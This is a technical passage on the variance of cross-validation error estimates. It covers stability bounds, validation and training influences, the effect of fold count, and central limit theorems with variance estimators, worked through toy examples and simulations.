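Suppose the learner predicts the training average, the loss is squared error, the outcomes are normal with variance 1, and t = 90. The bound from E[Δ_R²] is then 0.00049, twice the true ω of 0.00025, while the bound from S_ms is 0.045, about 180 times the true value. Nearly all of S_ms comes from changes in loss that average out over new observations, so they barely change the risk.

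Bounding γ takes a little more work. Write each held-out loss as the risk of the model that produced it plus a remainder, which averages to zero over new observations. The covariance of two losses from different folds then has three kinds of terms:

- The covariance of the two remainders is at most S_loss, by the swapping argument of Kumar and colleagues.
- The covariance of the two models' risks is at most ω, and so at most (t/2) × E[Δ_R²].
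- The remainder for observation i can also covary with the risk of the other model, because observation i helped to train it. If a fresh draw replaced observation i in that training set, this covariance would be zero. It is therefore due entirely to the change in risk that the swap causes, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most σ_e × √E[Δ_R²]. There are two such terms, one for each observation.

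Adding them up gives

∣γ∣ ≤ S_loss + 2σ_e × √E[Δ_R²] + (t/2) × E[Δ_R²]

Suppose S_ms is of order 1/n², as it is for the average and for regression with a fixed penalty. S_loss is then negligible, but the other two terms can both be of order 1/n. One is the product of the loss, which does not shrink with n, and a change in risk of order 1/n. The other is the sum of t contributions, each of order 1/n². The formula for Var(CV) multiplies γ by n − m, so a γ of order 1/n makes a contribution to the variance of the same order as that of σ_e².

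The naive estimate is therefore safe for the expected risk only if both S_loss and the typical change in risk, √E[Δ_R²], shrink faster than 1/n. For the training average with squared error, the change in risk is of order n^(−3/2), which is small enough.

### Two scores that follow the training average

Two invented examples show that covariances of order 1/n do occur. In both, the outcomes have mean μ and variance σ², and the learner predicts the average Ȳ_T of its training outcomes. The first example scores a new outcome Y as Y − Ȳ_T, and the second scores it as Y + Ȳ_T. Neither score is a sensible measure of error, but if the outcomes lie between 0 and 1, both scores are bounded, and adding 1 to the first makes both nonnegative without changing any variance.

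Swapping one training outcome shifts every score by the same amount, the difference between the two outcomes divided by t. S_loss is therefore 0, and S_ms is 2σ²/t². By the measures of the previous sections, both examples are very stable.

In both cases, each outcome enters the training averages used to test the t observations in the other folds, with weight 1/t each time, so the n training averages add up to the sum of all n outcomes. With the difference score, the sum of the outcomes and the sum of the training averages cancel, and the estimate is always 0. With the sum score, the estimate is always 2Ȳ, where Ȳ is the average of the whole sample, and its variance is 4σ²/n.

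The naive variance estimate is about σ²/n in both cases, because most of the variation in each score comes from its own outcome. The table gives exact values for n = 100, K = 10 and σ² = 1.

| Quantity | Score Y − Ȳ_T | Score Y + Ȳ_T |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation estimate | always 0 | 2Ȳ |
| Within-fold covariance ω | 0.0111 | 0.0111 |
| Between-fold covariance γ | −0.0123 | 0.0321 |
| Variance around the expected risk | 0 | 0.0400 |
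| Variance around the fold-model risk | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Average of the naive estimate | 0.0102 | 0.0098 |

In the difference example, the expected risk is 0, so the estimate has no error, yet the analyst would report 0 plus or minus 0.2. In the sum example, the true variance is four times the naive one, and a nominal 95% interval contains the expected risk only about 67% of the time. The naive estimate from fold averages can be even worse. With two folds, both fold averages in the sum example equal the sum of the two half-sample means, so the estimated variance is always zero.

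The naive variance estimate is right in both examples when the target is the fold-model risk. A model that predicts a has risk μ − a under the difference score and μ + a under the sum score. The K training averages have mean Ȳ, so the fold-model risk is μ − Ȳ or μ + Ȳ, respectively. In both cases, the cross-validation estimate minus this risk is Ȳ − μ, which has variance σ²/n. The shift in the fitted models changes the estimate and the risk by the same amount, so it cancels.

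### Two influences for every observation

O'Connell and Speiser give an exact formula for the variance around the expected risk. They separate the two ways an observation affects the estimate.

The validation influence of an observation z is the expected loss on z, averaged over all training sets of size t. It is high for observations that are hard to predict. The training influence of z is

T(z) = t × (expected risk of a model with z in its training set − expected risk)

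It is positive for observations that tend to make the fitted model worse. The factor t keeps it from shrinking merely because each observation makes up less of a larger training set.

In K-fold cross-validation both influences have weight 1/n. Each observation supplies one of the n held-out losses. It also trains K − 1 models, each of which produces a share 1/K of the estimate, and it changes each model's risk by T(z)/t on average. Since t = n(K − 1)/K, the total is

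(K − 1) × (1/K) × T(z)/t = T(z)/n

The estimate is therefore the expected risk plus the average, over the sample, of each observation's centred validation influence plus its training influence, plus a remainder from joint effects. A joint effect is the part that depends on two or more observations at once, beyond what each contributes alone. The observations are independent, so the variance is

Var(CV) = (σ_V² + σ_T² + 2c_VT)/n + variance of the joint effects

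where σ_V² and σ_T² are the variances of the two influences and c_VT is their covariance.

The separation uses Hoeffding's 1948 decomposition, which splits any function of independent inputs into uncorrelated parts for single inputs, pairs, triples and so on. The variances of these parts add up to exactly the total variance at every sample size. Since variances can't be negative, the variance from single inputs is a lower bound on the total.

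In the two linear examples, the validation influence is Y − μ plus a constant. The training influence is −(Y − μ) for the difference score and Y − μ for the sum score. Both influences have variance σ², and their covariance is −σ² and σ² respectively, so σ_V² + σ_T² + 2c_VT is 0 for the difference score and 4σ² for the sum score. The scores have no joint effects because they are linear in the outcomes.

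For the training average with squared error, joint effects occur only between pairs of observations. For n = 100, K = 10 and normal outcomes of variance 1, σ_V² is 2, σ_T² is 2/t² and c_VT is 2/t. These three terms add 0.02045 to the variance and the pairs add 0.00030, which gives the total of 0.02074 found earlier from the covariance matrix.

To connect the formula with that matrix, O'Connell and Speiser work out ω and γ to first order, which means up to terms that shrink faster than 1/n:

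ω ≈ σ_T²/t

γ ≈ [σ_T² × (t − m)/t + 2c_VT]/t

The σ_T² term in γ comes from the t − m training observations that the two models share, and the c_VT term comes from each observation being used to train the model tested on the other. In the variance, ω has a weight of about m and γ has a weight of t. The σ_T² terms then add up to σ_T² × [m/t + (t − m)/t] = σ_T², so the covariances contribute σ_T² + 2c_VT in total.

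The naive estimate from individual losses includes σ_V²/n but misses (σ_T² + 2c_VT)/n, which can be positive or negative because c_VT can be negative. This is why Austern and Zhou's limiting variance for the expected risk contains all three terms, while Bayle and colleagues' limiting variance for the fold-model risk contains only σ_V².

### When the training terms vanish

For many common combinations of model and loss, σ_T² and c_VT go to zero as the sample grows, and the naive variance estimate is then also correct for the expected risk. This happens when the analyst evaluates a model with the same smooth loss that the learner minimises.

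Suppose the fitted model converges to the one with the lowest expected loss, or risk, in its class, and the risk is smooth there. A single training observation moves the fitted model by order 1/t, but the risk changes only by order 1/t² because it is almost flat near its minimum. The training influence is t times this change, so it is of order 1/t and goes to zero as t grows. For example, for a sample mean fitted by least squares and scored by squared error, the training influence is [(Y − μ)² − σ²]/t.

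O'Connell and Speiser give logistic regression as an example. If the analyst fits it by maximum likelihood and reports the log-loss, the training terms vanish even when the logistic model is wrong, because maximum likelihood minimises that loss. If the analyst reports the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0–1 outcome, the training terms generally remain. They vanish if the logistic model is correct, because the true probabilities minimise both losses.

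Such a mismatch is common and can have a large effect. Suppose outcomes are waiting times with an exponential distribution of mean 1, the learner predicts their average, and the analyst reports the mean absolute error. The median, here 0.69, minimises expected absolute error, so the expected error is still increasing at the mean. A very long waiting time has a large loss when held out, and it also raises the average loss on the other observations by pulling the prediction further above the median. The terms are σ_V² = 0.459, σ_T² = 0.070 and 2c_VT = 0.249, so the true variance is 0.778/n and the naive estimate is 41% too small. A nominal 95% interval would have about 87% coverage in large samples.

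Penalties also create a mismatch, because a penalised learner minimises the loss plus the penalty, while the test error measures only the loss. Suppose outcomes are normal with mean 2 and variance 1, and the learner minimises the average squared error plus the square of its prediction. It then predicts half the training average, which is close to 1 in large samples. An outcome well above 2 has a large held-out loss, but in training it raises the prediction towards 2, which improves the model for other observations. The terms are σ_V² = 6, σ_T² = 1 and 2c_VT = −4. The true variance is their sum divided by n, or 3/n. The naive formula gives 6/n, so its error bar is 41% too long.

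This learner has a fixed penalty, so its S_ms is of order 1/n². Fixed penalties are the standard way to guarantee stability, but in this example the penalty also makes the naive variance wrong for the expected risk. If the penalty shrinks to zero as data accumulate, the fitted model approaches the minimiser of the loss and the mismatch disappears.

These results concern a fixed kind of learner as n grows. They offer little reassurance when there are many features relative to the sample size, as in the lasso simulation of Bates and colleagues, which had 500 features and 50 observations. Least squares evaluated with squared error uses the same loss for training and testing, but with 20 features and 25 observations its risk still changes sharply with sample size.

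### The size of the training terms in a simulation

O'Connell and Speiser tested their formula on simulated data with two features, each uniform between −1 and 1. The regression function was 1.5x₁ + 2 sin(3x₂) − 0.5. The outcome was either this function plus normal noise of variance 1 or a 0–1 variable whose log-odds equalled the function. The learner was a kernel smoother, which predicts a weighted average of all the training outcomes and gives more weight to observations with similar features. They fixed its bandwidth, the distance over which it averages, at 0.7, so the fitted curve is too smooth even with unlimited data and the training terms need not vanish.

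They scored the smoother by squared error, the Brier score and the AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC depends on pairs of observations, so it has its own versions of the three terms. The table gives the limiting values, which they calculated from the definitions rather than fitted to the simulations.

| Score | σ_V² | σ_T² | 2c_VT | Sum | σ_V² relative to the sum |
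|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 7.81 | 1.55 | −4.25 | 5.11 | 1.53 |
| Brier score | 0.0137 | 0.0025 | 0.0086 | 0.0248 | 0.55 |
| AUC | 0.184 | 0.002 | −0.011 | 0.174 | 1.06 |

For the Brier score, the training terms make up 45% of the first-order variance. In large samples, an interval based on σ_V² alone would cover the expected risk about 85% of the time instead of 95%. For squared error, the naive variance is 53% too large, and the same interval would cover the expected risk more than 98% of the time. The learner, the features and the regression function are the same in both rows, so an analyst cannot predict the direction of the error from the learner alone. The usual explanation for error bars that are too short, that overlapping training sets make the losses positively correlated, accounts only for the σ_T² column.

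To check the formula, they measured the variance of the estimate over 100,000 simulated data sets for each sample size (250, 500 and 1,000). They used two, five and ten folds, leave-one-out (except for the AUC), and repeated random splits. In all 51 comparisons, the measured variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the variance predicted with the effects of pairs included. It exceeded the first-order part alone by up to 23%, for two-fold cross-validation of the AUC with 250 observations. For ten-fold cross-validation of the other two scores at that sample size, the excess was about 3%.

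The agreement is good evidence that the formula and its constants are correct for this learner. It is weaker evidence of how large the training terms are in practice, because the experiment used one population and one deliberately oversmoothed method. The experiment also measured variances, not interval coverage, so the coverage figures above assume normality.

### Learners whose observations act jointly

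The three first-order terms describe the variance only if the joint effects are of smaller order than 1/n. That holds for smooth parametric models and for the kernel smoother, and the conditions of Austern and Zhou also guarantee it for a fixed number of folds. It fails for some learners whose S_ms is of order 1/n or larger.

For example, O'Connell and Speiser prove that the joint effects in one-nearest-neighbour regression always contribute at least 4σ⁴/n to the variance, where σ² is the noise variance, because each held-out loss depends on the product of two observations' noise. They simulated five-fold cross-validation with one feature, a sine-shaped trend and normal noise, at sample sizes of 250, 1,000 and 4,000. Products of two noise terms accounted for 40.5% of the variance at every size. Intervals that used the full variance contained the mean of the estimate 95% of the time. Omitting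 these products lowered this to 87%, with no improvement as the sample grew.

In the leave-one-out version, the dependence comes from pairs of observations that are each other's nearest neighbour. With one feature, about two thirds of observations belong to such a pair. The two members predict each other, so their squared errors are identical, but the naive formula counts them as two independent losses. For a smooth trend and normal noise, the naive estimate averages about 8σ⁴/n in large samples, whereas the true variance is about 15.7σ⁴/n.

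With the majority rule and coin-toss labels, all the variance comes from joint effects, because each loss depends on whether the test label agrees with the majority of the training labels. Every fitted model has risk 1/2, so the training influence is zero. If a coin toss also breaks ties, the expected loss is 1/2 whether the test label is 0 or 1, so the validation influence does not vary either. The first-order variance is therefore exactly zero, but the actual variance of ten-fold cross-validation on 100 observations is 0.0059.

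### Does a larger K increase the variance?

Textbooks and tutorials have long taught that leave-one-out has high variance. *Rademacher upper bounds for cross-validation errors with an application to the lasso* (2020) calls the growth of the variance with K "the high variance problem" and credits the account to a 2001 textbook by Friedman and colleagues. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) repeats the usual explanation, that the n training sets are very similar. Nachum and colleagues describe a related intuition, that many small folds should make the fold estimates more correlated. *Model validation in machine learning* (October 2026) still warns that any two of leave-one-out's training sets differ by only two observations and that its heavy computation does not guarantee a low variance.

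The 2018 tutorial points out that the variance *between* folds grows with K, since the loss on one observation varies more than the average loss on 50. But the analyst reports the average over all folds, and the variance of that average is a different quantity.

The example with the score Y + Ȳ_T shows that the overlap between training sets does not by itself determine the variance of the estimate. With 100 observations, the correlation between two fold averages is 1 for two folds, 0.29 for ten folds and 0.03 for leave-one-out. The correlation falls even though the training sets overlap more, because each smaller fold has more noise of its own. The growing number of pairs of folds offsets this fall, and the variance of the estimate is 4σ²/n for every K.

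O'Connell and Speiser prove that this balance holds in general to first order. Each observation's training influence has weight 1/n whatever K is, so the covariances add up to σ_T² + 2c_VT. K can therefore affect the leading variance only through the training size, and that effect disappears as n grows if the influences converge.

Their result assumes that the number of folds stays fixed as n grows and that the joint effects are of smaller order than 1/n. The learner must also depend only on its training set. Tuning within each training set is allowed, but a ridge penalty proportional to the full sample size n is not. Such a penalty would be heavier per observation in the smaller training sets, so the models would converge to different limits for different K.

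#### Smaller differences between fold counts

Fold counts still differ in the smaller terms of the variance, and those usually favour more folds. Random assignment to folds adds some noise of its own, because it decides which pairs of observations train together and which test each other. Leave-one-out has no such noise, since there is only one way to do it. O'Connell and Speiser conclude that no K-fold design has a lower variance than leave-one-out, up to terms smaller than 1/n², if two conditions hold:

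- Joint effects of three or more observations are negligible at order 1/n².
- The first-order variance does not increase with the size of the training set.

The table shows how much larger the measured variance was than that of leave-one-out in their simulations.

| Folds | Squared error, n = 250 | Brier score, n = 250 | Squared error, n = 1,000 | Brier score, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.8% | 18.7% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
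| 5 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Predicting with the training average gives the same ranking. With 100 normal outcomes, the variance of the cross-validated error is 0.0228 for two folds, 0.0210 for five, 0.0207 for ten and 0.0206 for leave-one-out.

Two-fold cross-validation has noticeably higher variance in these examples, but beyond five folds the differences are tiny. Ten-fold cross-validation requires 10 fits and leave-one-out requires 250 or 1,000, while a 1% reduction in variance shortens an error bar by only 0.5%. Variance is therefore a poor reason to choose or avoid leave-one-out with a smooth learner. The better argument for leave-one-out is its lower bias from training on nearly all the data.

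The condition on training size can fail. O'Connell and Speiser construct a case with 0–1 outcomes in which the learner predicts half the training average plus 3/8, which pulls the prediction towards 3/4. If the true proportion of 1s is between 5/12 and 1/2, the first-order variance increases with training size. The increase is small. With a proportion of 0.45, the first-order variance is only about 1% lower for training sets of 50 than for training sets of 99. They regard such cases as possible but contrary to how a well-behaved learner usually works.

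#### Repeating with fewer folds

An analyst who has time for ten fits could run ten-fold cross-validation once or five-fold cross-validation twice. O'Connell and Speiser show that the single run with more folds has the lower variance, again up to terms smaller than 1/n², under one further condition on the signs of the pair effects. The training average satisfies this condition because a training outcome on the same side of the mean as the test outcome reduces the test loss, whereas two training outcomes on the same side push the average away from the mean and raise the risk. In their squared-error simulation with 250 observations, the noise from fold assignment contributed 0.00014 to the variance with one ten-fold run and would contribute 0.00018 with two five-fold runs. Both are under 1% of the total variance, 0.021.

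The choice between folds and independent random splits matters far more. Ten random splits that each hold out a tenth of the data require as many fits as ten-fold cross-validation, but they leave about 35% of the observations untested and test others several times. In the same simulation, the variance of the squared-error estimate was 0.052 for random splits and 0.021 for ten-fold cross-validation. K-fold avoids this extra variance because it tests every observation exactly once. Nadeau and Bengio's well-known variance correction for random splits is exact to first order only for a particular ratio of c_VT to σ_T².

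#### Where fewer folds have lower variance

For the AUC, an intermediate number of folds can be best. Ordinary K-fold compares a positive case with a negative one only when both are in the same fold, so it uses 1/K of the available pairs. More folds give larger training sets but fewer comparisons. In the simulations, five folds had a slightly lower variance than ten at every sample size, for example 0.000770 against 0.000779 with 250 observations. Yousef's paired version compares every pair once. It divides the positive and negative cases into K folds separately and fits a model for every combination of one positive and one negative fold, which takes K² fits.

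The older belief is most accurate for learners that switch between models. The survey by Arlot and Celisse reports that earlier authors, including Breiman in 1996, described leave-one-out as highly variable for unstable learners. The majority rule with coin-toss labels is one such learner. On 100 observations, the variance of its cross-validated error is more than five times larger with leave-one-out than with two folds. This does not contradict O'Connell and Speiser's result, which assumes that joint effects are small, because those effects produce all of the variance here.

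The 2018 tutorial also cites experiments by Kohavi on real data sets, in which ten folds gave the best balance of bias and variance. These findings fit the theory if the learners make abrupt choices, as decision trees do when two features are almost equally good for a split. For these learners, the number of folds can change the variance substantially, and neither the naive error bar nor the first-order formula would reflect that change.

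## When the usual variance estimates are consistent

A variance formula gives a valid confidence interval only if the estimate's error is roughly normal in large samples and the analyst can estimate the variance from the data. Central limit theorems for cross-validation establish normality, and the best of them come with a variance estimate that works under nearly the same conditions. That estimate is essentially the naive one when the target is the fold-model risk, but the naive estimate works for the expected risk only with some learners and losses.

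### Why the ordinary theorem does not apply

The central limit theorem covers averages of n independent quantities with a common distribution and a finite variance σ². As n grows, the distribution of √n × (average − mean)/σ approaches the standard normal, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average contains the mean about 95% of the time. The theorem does not apply directly to held-out losses because they are not independent and their distribution changes with n, as the models train on more data. Its conclusion can be false for them.

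If the labels are 100 fair coin tosses, the majority rule has risk 1/2. Its leave-one-out cross-validation estimate is 1 in the 8% of samples with a tie and below 1/2 in all the others, so the estimate's error is far from normally distributed. The naive 95% interval contains the risk in about 86% of samples. Coverage approaches 95% as n grows, because ties become rare, but the estimate still falls below the risk in nearly every sample.

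Two of the earliest theorems for cross-validation had narrow conditions. According to *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Dudoit and van der Laan (2005) assumed a bounded loss and a learner that converges to the best possible rule, and excluded leave-one-out cross-validation. A 2015 theorem by LeDell and co-authors covered only the AUC with a bounded number of folds.

### Replacing the losses with independent terms

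Bayle and colleagues show that the cross-validation estimate minus the fold-model risk is almost an average of independent terms. This difference is exactly the average of the n centred losses, each of which is a held-out loss minus the risk of the model that produced it.

They then replace each centred loss with the centred validation influence of the same observation, which is its expected loss over all training sets of size t minus the expected risk. This replacement depends on only one observation, so the n replacements are independent, with variance σ_V². If d_i is the difference between the centred loss of observation i and its replacement, then

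√n × (CV − fold-model risk) = (sum of the n independent terms)/√n + (d_1 + … + d_n)/√n

The last term is the departure from independence. Bayle and colleagues prove that

Var[(d_1 + … + d_n)/√n] ≤ (3/2) × n(1 − 1/K) × S_loss

where n(1 − 1/K) is the training size t. The proof adds up the covariances of all n² ordered pairs of the d_i and divides by n:

- *An observation paired with itself.* For a fixed test observation, the centred loss is a function of t independent training observations. By the Efron–Stein inequality its variance is at most (t/2) × S_loss. The n such pairs contribute at most (t/2) × S_loss after the division.
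- *Two observations in the same fold.* Once the model is fixed, their differences are independent and average to zero, so these pairs contribute nothing.
- *Two observations in different folds.* Each helps to train the model that tests the other. The swapping argument that bounds the covariance between folds shows that each of these n × t covariances is at most S_loss, so together they contribute at most t × S_loss.

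The total is (3/2) × t × S_loss. If this is negligible compared with σ_V², the independent terms determine the distribution of the error. So the main condition is that S_loss is of smaller order than σ_V²/n.

The remaining condition keeps a few extreme observations from dominating the sum. It holds if the centred validation influence, divided by σ_V, has a moment of some order above two that stays bounded as n grows. The 0–1 loss satisfies this unless σ_V² shrinks to zero. Bayle and colleagues use a version of the central limit theorem that allows the distribution of the terms to change with n, so neither the fitted model nor σ_V² has to converge.

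Predicting with the training average, under squared error and normal outcomes with variance 1, shows how tight the bound is. If the outcomes have mean zero, d_i is −2 times outcome i times the training average, and the departure has variance exactly 8/t. The bound is 12/t. With ten folds and 100 observations, the variance is 0.089 and the bound is 0.133, both small next to σ_V² = 2.

| Learner (ten folds) | σ_V² | Bound on the departure, n = 100 | Bound, n = 1,000 |
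|---|---|---|---|
| Training average, squared error | 2 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 1-nearest neighbour, 80% of labels are 1 whatever the features | 0.058 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Majority rule, coin-toss labels | 0 | 5.7 | 18 |

Only the first learner meets the condition. For nearest neighbours, the bound stays about sixteen times larger than σ_V². The majority rule has no independent term because its expected loss is 1/2 for every observation.

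### A weaker condition when the number of folds is fixed

S_loss averages squared changes, so rare but enormous changes can make it infinite. For a fixed number of folds, Bayle and colleagues prove normality under a weaker condition. They subtract the validation influence from one fitted model's loss on each new observation, and require the variance of this difference across new observations to go to zero in probability, relative to σ_V². The fitted model may still be better or worse than average overall, but its loss must differ from the validation influence by nearly the same amount for every observation.

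In their example, the model predicts an outcome Y by the training average f of another variable X with the same mean, which we can take to be zero. The loss is Y² − 2Yf + f². Only the middle term depends on both the model and the new observation, and its variance across new observations is 4Var(Y)f². If X has a finite mean but infinite variance, S_loss is infinite, yet f still converges to zero and the normal limit holds.

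This version matters for classifiers scored by error rate. For the rule that predicts 1 whenever a measurement exceeds the training average, S_loss is about 0.45/t, so the bound on the departure does not shrink and the loss-stability condition fails. The weaker condition still holds if the labels are noisy enough to keep σ_V² above zero, because the fitted cutoff converges and its losses differ from those of the limiting cutoff only for observations between the two. Logistic regression scored by error rate should behave the same way.

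The weaker condition is of little use for leave-one-out, where the number of folds grows with n. But the bound is loose for such classifiers because it uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which allows for swapping two observations to change both of their losses whenever it changes one. With the cutoff rule, a swap changes a given loss with probability of order 1/t, but both losses with probability of order only 1/t². The departure therefore vanishes even for leave-one-out. The conditions in these theorems are sufficient, but a learner that fails them may still have a normal limit.

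### The within-fold and all-pairs estimators

Bayle and colleagues propose two estimates of σ_V². Both use only the n held-out losses from one run:

within-fold estimate = average over the K folds of the sample variance of the m losses in the fold

all-pairs estimate = [(e_1 − CV)² + … + (e_n − CV)²] / n

The interval is CV ± 1.96 × √(estimate/n). The all-pairs estimate is half the average squared difference over all pairs of losses. This equals (n − 1)/n times the ordinary sample variance, so the usual error bar uses essentially the same estimate.

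For 0–1 loss, the all-pairs estimate is CV(1 − CV). If a classifier makes 36, 44, 40, 38 and 42 mistakes in five folds of 200, the cross-validated error is 0.2, so the all-pairs estimate is 0.1600. The within-fold estimate is 0.1606. Both give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

The within-fold estimate is consistent under the same two conditions as the first normality theorem. Once a model is fixed, its m test losses are independent, so their sample variance is an unbiased estimate of the variance of that model's loss. The expectation of the within-fold estimate is therefore the average of this variance over training sets, which equals σ_e² − ω. Bayle and colleagues prove that

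σ_V² ≤ σ_e² − ω ≤ σ_V² + (t/2) × S_loss

If S_loss is of smaller order than σ_V²/n, the upper and lower limits are equal. In the training-average example with 100 observations, the expectation of the variance estimate is 2.044, compared with σ_V² = 2. The exact value of n times the variance around the fold-model risk is 2.089, so the estimate is about 2% too small on average. For 1-nearest neighbour with noisy labels, the limits differ, and the within-fold estimate converges to 0.218, while σ_V² is 0.058.

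The all-pairs estimate also compares losses from different folds, so differences in quality between the fold models affect it. Two fold models differ in n/K of their training observations. For the estimate to be consistent, Bayle and colleagues also require S_ms to be of smaller order than Kσ_V²/n. With ten folds, S_ms must shrink faster than 1/n, and with leave-one-out it only has to shrink to zero.

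When this extra condition fails, the interval is too wide for the fold-model risk. An example is the earlier learner whose fitted models are each right about everyone or wrong about everyone. Its cross-validation estimate equals the fold-model risk exactly, and its within-fold variance estimate is correctly zero. But if five of the ten models are wrong, the all-pairs variance estimate is 0.25, so the analyst would report an error bar for an estimate that has no error.

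With a fixed number of folds, the naive estimate based on the K fold averages is never consistent, because its degrees of freedom don't grow with n. With ten folds, it has only nine, and its standard deviation is about 47% of its mean in the limit. A 95% interval can allow for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.26, the value from Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. This interval is valid in the limit if the fold averages are close to independent and the fold models have nearly equal risks. It is on average about 12% wider than the interval based on the individual losses.

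### Leave-one-out

The within-fold estimate is undefined for leave-one-out cross-validation because a fold with one loss has no sample variance. The all-pairs estimate is still defined, and Bayle and colleagues believe they were the first to prove a variance estimator consistent for leave-one-out. Austern and Zhou had proved the within-fold estimate consistent under stronger conditions, but their result did not cover leave-one-out.

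Leave-one-out usually takes n fits, but ridge regression needs only one. Let r_i be the residual of observation i in the fit to all n observations, and let h_i be its leverage, the weight that the fit gives to the observation's own outcome when predicting it. The Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula, which updates a matrix inverse when one row of data disappears, gives

held-out prediction error of observation i = r_i / (1 − h_i)

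We can check this formula on the four-number example. A training average is least squares with only an intercept, so every leverage is 1/4. The value 13 has residual 13 − 10.5 = 2.5, and the formula gives 2.5/(3/4) = 3.33. The average of the other three values is 9.67, which is also 3.33 below 13. For many other learners, approximations to the leave-one-out estimate have an error of order 1/n², far smaller than the standard error.

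### Coverage on two real data sets

Bayle and colleagues tested the intervals on a classification problem and a regression problem. The classification data were Higgs particle-physics records with 28 features and two classes. The regression data were US flight records, and the learner predicted arrival delay from scheduled duration, distance, departure time and airline. The delay was measured on a logarithmic scale to shorten its long tails.

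They drew 500 training sets at each of eight sample sizes from 700 to 11,000 and ran ten-fold cross-validation on each. To find the true risk of the fitted models, they used 5 million separate records for the Higgs problem and the entire flight data set for the delay problem. The learners were a random forest, a small neural network and a penalised linear model (logistic regression for the Higgs classes, ridge regression for the flight delays).

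The intervals from the central limit theorem had coverage near 95% in all six tasks, even at n = 700. The two variance estimators gave almost identical results. Four competing methods also had coverage near 95%:

- a single hold-out set
- the t interval from fold averages
- Nadeau and Bengio's corrected interval for random splits
- an interval from five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation

Coverage of the uncorrected interval from ten random splits was clearly too low in every task. The intervals from the central limit theorem were the narrowest throughout, and the hold-out interval, which used only a tenth of the losses, was much wider. In a separate run of ridge regression on the unscaled flight features, the leave-one-out and ten-fold intervals were nearly identical.

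These results confirm the theory in favourable conditions. The target was the fold-model risk, and Bayle and colleagues chose settings to make each learner stable. The forests used single-split trees. The ridge penalty was 1,000,000, which shrinks a coefficient on a standardised feature to roughly 1–2% of its least-squares value when n = 11,000, and to even less in smaller samples. The fitted ridge model was therefore close to a constant, and the training data could hardly affect it. With 500 repetitions, each coverage figure also has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

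A harder test used trees of depth six and a neural network with a penalty of 0.0001 instead of 100. The intervals for a single learner still had good coverage. Bayle and colleagues attribute this to a large σ_V². Flight delays are hard to predict, so the losses vary widely between observations whatever the model, and the instability remained small by comparison. These settings did cause problems for tests comparing two learners, where much of this variation cancels.

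### The expected risk

When the target is the expected risk, the limiting variance in Austern and Zhou's 2020 theorem also includes the two training terms:

τ² = σ_V² + σ_T² + 2c_VT

Their theorems require a learner that ignores the order of its training data. For normality around the fold-model risk, according to Bayle and colleagues, they also require that:

- the average variance of a fitted model's loss converges to a nonzero constant
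- S_ms is of smaller order than 1/n
- the second-order version of S_ms, the expected squared change in Δ when a second training observation is replaced, is of smaller order than 1/n²

For the expected risk, O'Connell and Speiser say they use fourth-moment versions of such conditions for both the loss and the fitted model's risk. The number of folds may grow with n.

Lei gives a shorter proof with fewer conditions. For the fold-model risk, his theorem requires S_ms to be of smaller order than σ_V²/n, for any number of folds. The all-pairs estimate is then consistent under a tail condition. The requirement on S_ms is stricter than the corresponding one on S_loss, but it covers both the normal limit and the variance estimate.

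In his proof for the expected risk, he reveals the n observations one at a time and records how each one changes the expected value of the fold-model risk. These n changes sum to the difference between the fold-model risk and the expected risk. The change from observation i is its training influence divided by n, plus a remainder that arises because the observation's effect depends on those revealed before it. The remainders are uncorrelated, and n times the variance of their sum is at most about (n³/2) × Q, where Q is the expected squared change in Δ_R when a second training observation is replaced.

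The remainders are therefore negligible if Q is of smaller order than τ²/n³. For the training average, Q is 16/t⁴. With ten folds and 100 observations, the bound on the remainders is 0.12, while τ² is about 2. The remaining part is an average of n independent terms, each the sum of an observation's two influences, so the ordinary central limit theorem applies. Lei's theorem requires a small Q, an S_ms of smaller order than τ²/n, a positive τ² and a tail condition.

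The condition that τ² be positive excludes cases in which the two influences cancel, like the score Y − Ȳ_T, whose cross-validation estimate is always 0. The covariance of the influences was negative both in O'Connell and Speiser's simulation with squared error and in the example with a fixed penalty. They didn't cancel completely in either example, but an analyst can't assume that σ_V² is a lower limit on τ². These examples also show that Lei's reason for considering cancellation unlikely is not reliable. Lei expects the influences to be positively correlated, because a good observation should both have a low loss and improve the model.

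#### Estimating the larger variance

No function of the held-out losses alone estimates τ² in general. For example, the naive estimate is about the same for the scores Y − Ȳ_T and Y + Ȳ_T, but their true variances are 0 and 4σ²/n. Bayle and colleagues say that variance estimation for the expected risk needs more work. Lei writes that it is unclear how to estimate τ² consistently without observations from outside the cross-validated sample.

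He shows that a small number of fresh observations is enough to estimate τ². The analyst replaces one observation with a fresh one, reruns cross-validation on the same folds and multiplies the change in the estimate by n. Half the mean square of these scaled changes, over many different replacements, estimates τ². For the score Y + Ȳ_T, the cross-validation estimate is 2Ȳ, so each scaled change is twice the difference between two outcomes, and half the mean square is 4σ², the correct value. For Y − Ȳ_T, the cross-validation estimate does not change, so the estimate of τ² is correctly zero.

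The number of fresh observations must grow with n, but it can grow very slowly, and Lei suggests holding out √n observations. With 10,000 observations and ten folds, that would mean 100 replacements and about 900 additional fits, because each replacement affects nine of the ten fold models. If the changes are roughly normal, the estimated standard error would typically be within about 7% of the true one. The earlier condition on S_ms is enough for consistency when the number of folds K is fixed. When K grows with n, consistency requires slightly more stability, so either S_ms must be of smaller order than τ²/(nK) or the loss must satisfy a second-order condition.

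### When one interval serves several targets

Lei also gives a condition under which it does not matter whether the target is the fold-model risk or the expected risk. The condition is that √E[Δ_R²], the typical change in a model's risk when one training observation is replaced, is of smaller order than σ_V/n. The Efron–Stein bound on the variance of a fitted model's risk is then of smaller order than σ_V²/n, so the gap between the two risks is negligible next to the error bar. As a result, τ² and σ_V² agree in the limit, the second-order condition is unnecessary, and the naive interval is valid for both targets.

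The training average meets this condition. With ten folds and 100 observations, the variance of a fitted model's risk is 0.00025, about 1% of σ_V²/n. Learners usually meet it too when they are scored with the same smooth loss they minimise.

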